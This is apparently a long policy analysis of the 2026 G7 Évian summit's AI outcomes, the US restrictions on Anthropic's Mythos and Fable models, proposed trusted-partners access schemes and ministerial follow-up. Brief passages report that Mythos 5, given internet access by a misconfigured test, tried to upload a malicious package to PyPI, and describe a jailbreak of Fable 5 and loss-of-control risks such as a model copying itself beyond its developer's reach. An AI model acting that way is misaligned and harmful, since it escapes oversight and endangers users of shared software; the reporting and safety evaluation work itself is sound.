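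The difference is easier to defend for some parts of the platform than for others. French and American agencies cannot share details of unrepaired software flaws with a government they suspect of attacking that software, and they cannot work with China on preventing it from obtaining models. But a standard for testing whether a model copies itself or helps to make a biological weapon would be more useful if Chinese developers followed it too, and China has its own reasons to fear such models. By putting both kinds of work into one forum, Macron excluded China from the work on testing, where its cooperation would help most.

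Supporters of a smaller group can reply that an agreement could start with the United States and its allies. Most of the strongest models are American, so a standard applied by these countries would cover those models from the beginning, and other countries could adopt it later. Talks that include everyone tend to move slowly, and China can take part in the dialogue on AI governance that the UN has already set up.

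Unnamed sources quoted by The National argued instead that trusted partners should exchange innovations so that China would not catch up. That aim makes a wider agreement harder to reach.

On the day Macron spoke, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi announced from Beijing a world AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, according to Clubic's *Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA* (2026). China had first proposed such a body in July 2025, and it paired the idea with support for open models. Open membership does not guarantee equal influence, and China would benefit from standards written in an organisation it founded, much as the United States would in one it led. But the offer is attractive to countries that were not invited to Évian.

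The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the summit as "flexible geometry", in which a small club works with different outsiders on different subjects. It sees practical benefits in this, but also serious questions about legitimacy and representation. Brazil, Egypt and India, three of Macron's five outside partners at Évian, already meet China in the BRICS group of emerging economies and could join both his platform and Wang's organisation.

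## What the leaders signed

Neither Macron's platform nor von der Leyen's partnership appears in the texts the leaders adopted at Évian. The leaders mentioned frontier models in a single paragraph of a statement on economic growth, where they asked finance officials and cybersecurity experts to keep talking. Their only agreed wording on evaluating AI models concerns the safety of children.

### Nine statements, none on AI

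The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, which Macron listed at his closing press conference. They covered geopolitical issues, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None was devoted to AI, although the leaders had adopted a separate statement on AI at Kananaskis a year earlier.

AI comes up in three of the nine texts, those on growth, minors and cancer. The most closely related subjects in the other six are digital infrastructure, the online platforms that people smugglers use, and North Korean cybercrime.

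The timetable explains part of this. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that the leaders had released six of the nine texts by around midnight on 16 June. They met the AI executives only the next day. But the statements on growth and minors came out at the end of the summit, so the leaders could still have included a stronger passage on frontier models if all the members had wanted one.

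### Frontier models in the growth statement

The passage on frontier models is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). It is 106 words long, just over 1% of the 9,161 words in the nine texts. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, but Brazil and India did not.

The leaders first asked their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. The ministers and governors are to do this with financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders set no deadline and asked for no report. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters story on techpartner.news, describes this as tasking officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial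 stability, productivity and labour markets. That is stronger than the leaders' wording, because an assessment normally ends in findings and a discussion need not.

Finance officials have reason to care about frontier models, and not only because of the risk of cyberattacks. Banks that rely on the same few models may make the same mistakes or lose access at the same time, as Anthropic's customers did on the evening of 12 June. Finance ministers could therefore raise the US order under this mandate, though the leaders did not mention the order.

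The second request went to the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which has advised finance ministers and central bank governors on cyber risks to the financial system since 2015. The group brings together officials from finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, and issues non-binding guidance. The leaders asked it to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", in light of "recent developments" in frontier models. They did not specify whether those developments were the hacking abilities of Mythos, the US order or both.

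If a new model found a flaw in software that many banks use for payments, the group could help central banks and supervisors warn each other and agree on advice for the banks. It could not make the developer give European banks access to the model, and its work would not cover a hospital or power company whose software had the same flaw.

The leaders also encouraged "further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups. This is the closest they came to Macron's wish for national agencies to cooperate first. But they confined the dialogue to existing groups rather than create the new forum he had described.

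### Export restrictions and dependence

In the growth statement, the leaders called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", five days after the United States had restricted exports of two AI models to its allies. Europeans could have applied this language to the Anthropic order, but it appears in a paragraph on energy and other commodities, and Washington would reply that a national security measure is not arbitrary.

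The G7 declaration on critical minerals includes a similar complaint about countries that "weaponize economic dependencies". There the leaders were concerned about their countries' heavy dependence on China for minerals. They also agreed to coordinate on "technology control" to protect the industries that process and use these minerals, but did not say that a member should consult the others before restricting a technology those members rely on.

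In a sentence on "critical technologies" in the growth statement, the leaders promised to look for weak points in strategic sectors to reduce excessive dependence and prevent technology leaks. A French official could read this as a reference to American AI, and an American official as a reference to Chinese espionage. The American reading fits better because the sentence follows a complaint about the market-distorting policies usually attributed to China.

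### The wording on evaluations

The G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors contains the most promising phrase for anyone who wants common testing of AI models. The leaders wrote that science and policy benefit from "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" of AI models and algorithmic systems. The stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety".

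Bitter quotes the first part without this ending and presents it as a unanimous agreement on AI cooperation, but in context it is much narrower. It could still cover frontier models, because children use chatbots built on them. An evaluator might test whether a chatbot encourages a lonely 13-year-old to harm herself, or whether it continues a sexual conversation after the user gives her age. The wording does not cover tests of whether the same model can hack into a bank or help someone make a biological weapon.

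The commitment is also weaker than the phrase suggests. The leaders recognised that shared data and common methods are useful, and promised to work with "relevant stakeholders" to support research and evaluations. They did not name an evaluator, require companies to share data, or require models to be tested before release.

### Chatbots, fakes and the protection of children

The call on minors, which covers everyone under 18, contains the most detailed AI commitments adopted at Évian. All five partner countries supported it.

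The leaders recognised that chatbots, which they called "conversational artificial intelligence", bring both opportunities for education and risks to children's well-being and safety. They said it was important for providers to switch on child safety settings by default "in a timely manner", including parental controls and ways to establish a user's age. The digital ministers had been more specific about the dangers in May. According to the G7 Research Group, they named grooming, sexual exploitation, and deceptive, violent and coercive interactions, and called on the AI industry to endorse a set of voluntary principles against online child sexual abuse.

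The leaders used their firmest language about sexual images. They said they remained "strongly committed to prohibiting" the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material, and called the ban a "non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI systems. They said providers "must" detect and remove such material on their platforms. They also committed to prohibiting criminal activity involving intimate images made or shared without consent, including deepfakes. Each country would act under its own laws, so even these commitments created no common legal duty.

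The leaders supported the industry's "ongoing efforts" to make its technical methods for marking AI-generated content more reliable and, "when feasible", compatible with each other. The aim is to help children tell authentic material from synthetic material. Macron had presented marking as a matter of democracy, but the leaders did not mention elections or political fakes in this passage. They also did not require platforms to keep the marks or show them to users.

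The leaders welcomed the ministers' seven principles on protecting minors and told the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026. This is the only AI-related request from Évian with a deadline.

The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, in *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, read the text as a call to hold companies accountable for assessing and reducing risks to children at an early stage. The leaders called accountability "essential" but did not say who should hold the companies to account or what penalty they might face. The group is right that the test will be holding firms accountable, since only national governments and the EU can enforce what the text calls for.

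### AI in the fight against cancer

In their call on cancer, the G7 leaders mentioned AI three times, always as a useful tool. Their most concrete idea concerns rare cancers in children and young adults, which no single country has enough patients to study. The leaders want researchers to combine clinical, genetic and imaging data from several countries without transferring the data directly, using AI where appropriate. One way to do this is to send a copy of a model to each hospital, train it on the records there, and combine only the trained copies.

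The leaders also want AI to help bring research results into treatment faster, detect cancers earlier and support doctors' decisions. They only "intend to work towards" these aims, but they agreed on them more easily than on anything about frontier models.

### What Macron and von der Leyen asked for

The table compares their main requests on AI with the adopted texts.

| Request | Made by | What the leaders adopted |
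|---|---|---|
| International regulation of frontier models | Macron | Nothing |
| A platform where democracies agree on common standards | Macron | No new body; more dialogue in existing G7 groups |
| Exchange of information on AI and security | Both | A request to the Cyber Expert Group, limited to finance |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Macron | Support for the industry's own work, to help children |
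| Cooperation between evaluators before release | Von der Leyen | Support for impartial evaluations of children's safety, with nothing on release |
| Faster adoption in industry and healthcare | Von der Leyen | Uses of AI against cancer; nothing on manufacturing |
| Joint investment by Europe and the United States | Von der Leyen | Nothing |
| Access for allies to the best American models | Both | Nothing |

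Macron may still have been right that the leaders agreed to work on a platform, because they could have agreed privately without writing it down. But an oral agreement is easy to abandon, and outsiders cannot check what each leader accepted.

The G7 leaders created new bodies for issues other than AI. The *Leaders' declaration on the fight against drug trafficking* (2026) set up a network of ports and gave ministers until November 2026 to get it working. On critical minerals, the leaders created a cooperation platform and set a target of reducing their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to under 60% by 2030. The United States accepted both texts, so its general dislike of new international bodies cannot fully explain why AI got neither a platform nor a target.

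### Counting the commitments

The G7 Research Group defines a commitment as a precise promise of future action that the leaders make together in public. Deciding what qualifies takes judgement. Kirton counted 182 commitments in the nine Évian texts, including 21 in the growth statement and 14 in the call on minors. Six weeks later, Kirton counted 172 in the same texts, including 16 on growth and 10 on minors.

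Digital matters made up 47% of the leaders' commitments in 2025, according to Bitter, and a smaller share in 2026. The 2025 figure corresponds to 70 of 149 commitments. *G7 France* reports that just over two-thirds of the 70 were on AI and the rest were on quantum computing and other digital technology.

Bitter gives no percentage for 2026, but it was probably about a tenth. All 10 commitments on minors, the requests on AI and quantum technology in the growth statement, and the three mentions of AI in the cancer call would add up to about 17 out of 172.

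Bitter attributes the fall to the large total number of commitments and to the space taken by wars and economic problems. He argues that the substance of the digital commitments more than made up for their small number. The meeting with executives supports his view, since leaders had never before discussed access to frontier models with the people who build them. The texts support it much less, because the wording he relies on about evaluations concerns children. Kirton rates the summit's overall performance as strong, but the only technology result he names is the protection of children.

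*2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), a separate study by the same research group, compared the texts with goals that the group's analysts had written before the summit. The five digital goals averaged 72%, a B−. Child safety scored highest, at 90%. International cooperation on assessing AI risks received 75%, which seems generous given that the score was based on the request to finance ministers and the dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The analysts found nothing on energy for AI, a subject on which the digital ministers had negotiated hard in May. The 72% average is less impressive than it looks, because even a goal that the leaders ignored completely receives 45%.

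### How compliance is scored

The group also checks whether governments do what their leaders promised. It cannot follow every commitment, so it chooses a sample that reflects the summit's subjects and the presidency's priorities. It chose 20 commitments from the Kananaskis summit, including six on the digital economy, and monitored them during the following year.

For each commitment, analysts look for relevant actions by the seven countries and the EU. They give each member 100% for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance and 0% for none, then average the eight results. If five members complied fully, two partly and one not at all, the score would be 75%. Because partial compliance counts towards the average, a score of 75% does not mean that governments kept three-quarters of their promises.

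The result depends heavily on which commitments the group includes:

| Commitments | Number assessed | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2018–2023 | 4 | 92% |
| Digital technology, all years to 2025 | 22 | 74% |
| Digital technology, 2025 summit, by December 2025 | 6 | 83% |
| All subjects | Not given | 78% |

The G7's record on digital technology as a whole is therefore slightly worse than average. The 92% for AI is based on so few commitments that one more score of 50% would lower it to 84%.

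Compliance scores also do not measure how valuable a promise was. Finance ministers would do what the leaders asked at Évian by putting AI on the agenda of one meeting, and could get full marks whatever they say there. A high score does not show that a policy made anyone safer, or that a government adopted it because of the G7, since the government may have planned it anyway.

The scores also don't reflect harm in areas where the leaders promised nothing. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), published four days after the US order, reports a score of 84% for the United States on its digital commitments from Kananaskis. Cutting its allies off from two of the strongest AI models did not lower that score, because the group was scoring promises on other matters, such as helping small firms adopt AI.

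## The trusted partners scheme and the return of access

The leaders adopted no text on access to American models, but their governments had been discussing it since the first evening of the summit. They were considering a trusted partners scheme that would let selected allied countries or companies use models the United States withheld from other foreigners. The United States ended its order against Anthropic two weeks later without creating such a scheme, and no government is known to have announced one by early December.

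### The talks with Lutnick

On Monday 15 June, representatives of several countries raised the idea with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The Financial Times reported the story first, and Reuters followed on Tuesday, citing three unnamed diplomatic sources. According to the Reuters story, which Arab News carried as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), one source described the conversations with Lutnick and another said the partners could be countries or companies.

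The published accounts do not identify the governments that raised the idea or give Lutnick's answer. The headline attributes the discussion to G7 leaders, but the source spoke of "country representatives", who may have been ministers or advisers. A White House official said only that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on its security concerns. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the scheme a summit compromise, which is too strong a term for an idea no leader announced.

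Macron said on the record on 17 June that he expected progress in the coming weeks on broadening access to the leading American models, Stargardter reported. In the remarks reported, he gave no date and did not say whether access would come through a scheme, an exemption for allies or the end of the order.

The EU also approached Anthropic directly and planned a meeting in San Francisco for 18 June. But Anthropic could not restore access without a licence, so Brussels had to talk to the White House as well, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Washington's refusal to make an exception for Britain, one of its closest intelligence partners, suggests that it was not yet ready to treat foreigners differently according to how much it trusted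 their governments, as a scheme with countries as members would have required.

### What a scheme would have to decide

The scheme could admit whole countries or individual organisations. Admitting a whole country is quick and would cover its hospitals and small firms, but it means trusting every organisation there. South Korea is an American ally, yet one of its telecoms companies was the Mythos user that US officials suspected of ties to China. Admitting organisations one at a time avoids this problem, but somebody has to vet each of them. Each member country could vet its own, but the United States would then have to accept, for example, the French cybersecurity agency's judgement of a French power company.

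Members would also need to know what they may use a model for. The diplomats spoke of cyber defence, but a model that lets a power company scan its own software for flaws also lets it scan somebody else's. The developer would have to ask for proof that the customer owns the system being scanned, or monitor what the customer does. Allied governments might object to a defence-only rule, because Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, as Chatham House notes.

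Membership by organisation would simplify the identity checks that Anthropic could not manage on 12 June, because Anthropic would have to recognise a member's account but would not need the passport of each person using it. It would still need rules for contractors and for subsidiaries in countries outside the scheme.

A member could pass on its access by sharing a password, by building an application that forwards other people's requests, or by collecting answers to train a rival model. Developers can limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This creates a risk for a foreign agency, because a record of what Mythos found in its systems would reveal their weak points. Anthropic plans an alternative that keeps the records on the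 customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there.

The scheme must also give somebody the power to withdraw a partner's access. The United States would insist on that power, and partners would want a notice period, a stated reason and a way to appeal, because without these they could still lose their AI tools overnight.

### Two letters and a new safeguard

After the shutdown of 12 June, some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, the version from April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, which had been offered access but had not yet started using the model, did not get it.

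On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which he listed in an annex to a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list had more than 100 institutions, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick also dropped the licence requirement for foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 even though French banks could not.

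Lutnick used the same phrase as the diplomats at Évian for nearly the opposite arrangement. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used it before the summit for organisations that receive a model before general release, so its appearance in the letter is not evidence that Lutnick had adopted the allies' idea. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

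The letter left Fable 5 blocked, although it has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This was probably because Washington could check about a hundred institutions but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" (the danger that a technology reaches someone who should not have it). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

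Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but the model would also refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. By this account, the shutdown ended after Anthropic fixed a minor fault. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted much weaker ones.

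Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The draft scale covers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. The scale could also help a trusted partners scheme by giving governments a shared basis for deciding when to cut off access.

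Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share it with them, but it was still coordinating with the US government on expanding access to the international members of Project Glasswing. The US government therefore kept some influence over foreign access after it dropped the licence requirement.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

The government influenced OpenAI's next release without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but at first limited access to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had asked for the limit after seeing the models and launch plans. Twenty partners got access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

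Sources differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

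OpenAI had good reason to comply, having just seen a rival lose its two best products in one evening. For allies, an informal request is in some ways worse than an order, because Lutnick's letter to Anthropic at least had a legal basis that a customer could challenge in court and a list to which he could add names. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, warned that the Anthropic order might be "the tip of the spear" in turning AI development into a security matter, and the GPT-5.6 release supports that reading.

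### Did the summit bring the models back?

Macron's forecast came true for Fable 5 exactly two weeks after he made it, and the summit may have contributed. Allies had pressed Lutnick in person. Trump and Amodei had met at Évian, and Trump later said he no longer considered Anthropic a threat to national security. The Next Web suggested that the meeting had softened his position.

There is stronger evidence that the restrictions ended because of talks between Anthropic and the administration, which began before the summit and continued daily after it. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz. Brown met Lutnick for the talks while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, so Amodei's meeting with Trump was probably not decisive. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson also attribute the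 end of the restrictions to weeks of discussion between the department and the company about safeguards.

The order in which people regained access supports the same conclusion. If pressure from allies had driven the decision, Washington would probably have let some of them in early. Instead it refused Britain, the first release excluded every foreign organisation, and foreigners regained access to Fable 5 only when it was restored to everyone.

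These accounts come largely from the two parties to the talks, and neither had a reason to credit foreign lobbying. The government could present the outcome as proof that its order had worked, and Anthropic as proof that its safeguards were sound. There was also pressure from elsewhere. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A customer had also gone to court. The summit may have improved relations between Trump and Anthropic, but nothing published so far shows that it changed the decision or its timing.

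### Who had access by December

The Commission still did not have access to Mythos on 1 July. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the meantime, it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reported that OpenAI had offered the model to European partners in May, when most governments could not get Mythos.

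On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, and could compare them. Anthropic had promised access three months earlier (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

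By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a small set of vetted organisations, and ENISA was not among them, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5.2 followed in November. It scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 78.3% for version 5.1. ENISA is not known to have received either version, so by December it was probably studying a model two versions behind the latest.

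ENISA seems to have its access by agreement rather than by legal right, which makes it easier to lose. BDM links the access to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that article covers developers' duties, and the power to examine a model belongs to the Commission's AI Office. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

The table shows what is publicly known about access in Europe.

| Users in Europe | Access | Main condition |
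|---|---|---|
| The public and ordinary companies | Anthropic's Fable models | Safeguards limit work on hacking and biology |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 and OpenAI models including GPT-6 Astra, as of September | Agreements with the developers |
| Security teams and life scientists | Mythos 5.2, if Anthropic accepts them | Vetting by Anthropic |
| National governments | No public list | Not known |

Security teams apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also offers fuller hacking abilities on less powerful models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The program is the closest thing to a working trusted partners scheme, but a company runs it and can change the terms. There is no public count of European organisations with access to Mythos.

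Governments had only looser arrangements. In July an EU delegation visited the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue, including how often the two sides would meet and at what level. Axios expected the dialogue to cover frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity. Regnier said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels feared having to weaken its rules in exchange for access.

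Washington also had a formal programme for exporting AI, the American AI Exports Program, under which selected groups of companies can get help with financing, easier export licences and government support in winning foreign deals. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reported in August that the programme's exact form was still unknown. Easier licences could help foreign customers indirectly, but the programme supports American sellers and gives allied governments no right to a model.

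### Better defences for some

The argument for sharing restricted models with allies is that they run much of the same software as the United States. If an Italian power company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a common control system and tells the manufacturer, American power companies get the fix too. With more defenders looking, more flaws will be fixed before criminals have similar tools. Kerry also wanted allied safety institutes to take part in reviews of the leading models.

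But each additional user makes a leak or an accident more likely. In September Anthropic published an evaluation in which a badly configured test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet. The model then tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code, BDM reported. A foreign agency that receives such a model needs a secure place to test it as well as trustworthy staff.

Countries outside a scheme would gain something from it but could also lose. Chatham House expects the talk of a scheme for certain countries to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap. Suppose a German bank found a flaw in a widely used database program. A bank in Kenya would get the fix when the manufacturer published it. Attackers would get it too, and could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who was slow to install the update. A scheme also would not help with software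 that the Kenyan bank had written itself, unless the bank could use the model on its own code.

Al Majalla foresees ranks among American allies under the scheme, some with broad access and others with little, and new leverage for Washington over all of them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls so that nobody "imposed" them. His country is not a democracy but is a close American partner in AI, so a scheme based on trust could admit governments that Macron's platform of democracies would leave out.

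The defensive benefit justifies sharing access with a limited number of vetted organisations, and membership should depend on what they protect as well as where they are. The gap between members and non-members would be smaller if members had to report flaws to manufacturers promptly and if some memberships went to organisations that defend software used in poorer countries. Anthropic could make both changes through its own programme without waiting for a treaty, though its dispute with Washington over the South Korean company shows how quickly the US government might object.

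## The ministers' follow-up, September to December 2026

At Évian, Macron had said ministers would meet in September to finish the work on his platform of democracies. G7 ministers did discuss AI safety on 22 September, but they are not known to have published anything. They met formally online on 20 October but adopted no joint text. In its statement as chair, France mentioned a high-level group on frontier models as one option. In November Macron gathered some leaders and companies around a separate declaration, which the United States did not sign.

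### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

On 16 September von der Leyen gave her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She called for "pacing" the development of frontier models because they could be so disruptive, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In June she had urged the G7 "to win the battle of adoption". The two aims are partly compatible, since a hospital can adopt today's models while developers take longer over the next ones.

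Pacing can mean a pause in training, a minimum interval between releases, or a rule that a developer must prove that its current safeguards work before it builds a stronger model. The EU has legal power over only part of this. Its AI Office can fine a frontier developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company in California from training the model, using it internally or selling it to Americans.

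Members of the European Parliament gave the idea a mixed reception. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported sceptics' objection that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe. The objection has merit, because if only Europe slowed down, its companies would get new models later than everyone else, and its banks and hospitals might face attackers who already had those models. Help from Britain would extend Europe's reach a little, since Google DeepMind is based in London and British law could apply to research done there, but most frontier developers would still answer mainly to the US government.

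Europe is also behind in building models, so slower progress at the frontier would give Mistral time to catch up. American officials could easily see a European request to slow development as industrial policy, even if von der Leyen made it for safety reasons.

### Canada's "technology stability board"

On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board", which would evaluate AI models before their release. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), a Canadian Press story, adds that Solomon had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. A week earlier, Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, a comparison he had reportedly already made at Évian.

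As Solomon described it, the new board would do more than the Financial Stability Board, which inspired it and which leaves the examination of individual banks to national regulators. A board that evaluated unreleased AI models itself would need specialist staff, a lot of computing power and permission from the developers and perhaps the US government. Canada could avoid most of these requirements with a more modest design, in which national institutes did the testing and the board compared their methods and results.

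According to the headline, Solomon was "working with G7" to set up the organisation, but he had described only conversations. On 23 September he said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*. Governments advocate for things that others have yet to agree to, and no other G7 government is known to have publicly endorsed the board.

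According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France did not sign that week's appeal by more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI. This is surprising given Macron's call for regulation in June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning their own standards body at the time.

Canada made more progress with a single partner, Britain. The two countries renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, during a visit by Solomon to London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

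### The online meeting of 20 October

France's AI and digital minister chaired the October meeting, which covered AI security and the protection of minors. All seven G7 countries, including the United States, took part, as did the EU and the OECD. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, the partners in Macron's G7+, joined only for the talks on minors.

Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation of France's statement on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the statement in detail. France began with the benefits of AI, such as higher productivity, better public services and advances in science and medicine. It then distinguished between risks from the models themselves and risks from the people using them.

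France's list of risks from the models included cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for example because it has copied itself to computers that its developer cannot reach. In May the ministers had mentioned design flaws and security vulnerabilities, which a company can treat much like ordinary software faults. Loss of control is a more serious concern, and Macron had not raised it in his closing statement at Évian.

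Under misuse, France listed cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, as the ministers had in May.

The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's life to identify, assess and reduce these risks, including before release. The Hiroshima code of 2023 had included much the same requests to companies, but the ministers had left pre-release tests out of their May text. American representatives, who had resisted any talk of regulating the industry in May, did take part in the October discussion. France described these measures as steps that developers could take, so the ministers were still discussing voluntary action.

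France also reported that G7 members need to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about risks and incidents. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and who may see the report. Access is particularly sensitive. If a company finds a way around its model's safeguards, other developers may need to know at once because the same trick could work on their models. But the more people read the report before the companies have fixed the problem, the more likely it is to reach an attacker.

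France proposed to draw on organisations that already exist, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts:

- National bodies in the G7 countries, such as government institutes that test models.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on testing methods.
- Standards organisations, namely ISO and IEC worldwide and ETSI, CEN and CENELEC in Europe.
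- The OECD's working party on AI governance.
- The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process.

This list left little room for Solomon's board, at least as a new organisation. Using existing bodies costs little at first, but some of them are slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and by then a test written for today's models may be too easy to be useful. The reporting framework has also attracted fewer organisations than France and the OECD had hoped. More than 50 pledged in May to report under its second version, and 31 had published answers by 2 October.

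France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and members are to discuss how to launch it.

### What a chair's statement is worth

Every member accepts every sentence of a joint declaration, so anyone can later remind each government of what it agreed to. The May text, reproduced by the G7 Research Group as *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". CP24 reported that it took months to negotiate.

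A chair's statement is the host's own account of a meeting. The host normally consults the other members and tries not to misrepresent them, but does not need their approval for the wording. A minister who dislikes a passage can later say it was the chair's view. Hosts often use such texts when members disagree, as Canada did on Ukraine at Kananaskis in 2025.

In October, France wrote that its presidency "recognised" that the risks of frontier models were inherently global, that ministers "discussed" measures for developers, and that members were "able to consider" ways to coordinate. None of these statements is a promise, and the one on global risks commits only France to that view.

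France has not publicly explained why it issued a chair's statement. It may have had too little time to negotiate a joint text, but more likely at least one member, probably the United States, would not have signed one with this content. Three weeks later Macron used almost the same sentence about "inherently global" risks in a declaration that the United States did not sign. G7 foreign ministers could still agree on a joint text about other matters that autumn, published by France Diplomatie as *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026).

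The weaker form did have the advantage of letting France write about loss of control and action before release without bargaining over each word. In May the ministers had agreed only to continue discussing a shared understanding of how to assess risks, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. The October statement shows what those discussions covered, and the next chair can use it as a draft.

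### The option of a high-level group

France's most specific idea was a dedicated high-level group to help the G7's separate groups of officials coordinate, especially when a serious, fast-moving incident involving a frontier model affected several policy areas. France listed four existing channels in a footnote, which 春夏冬 summarises.

| Existing G7 channel | Who takes part, or which ministers it serves |
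|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not specified in the footnote |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' work under France's presidency |

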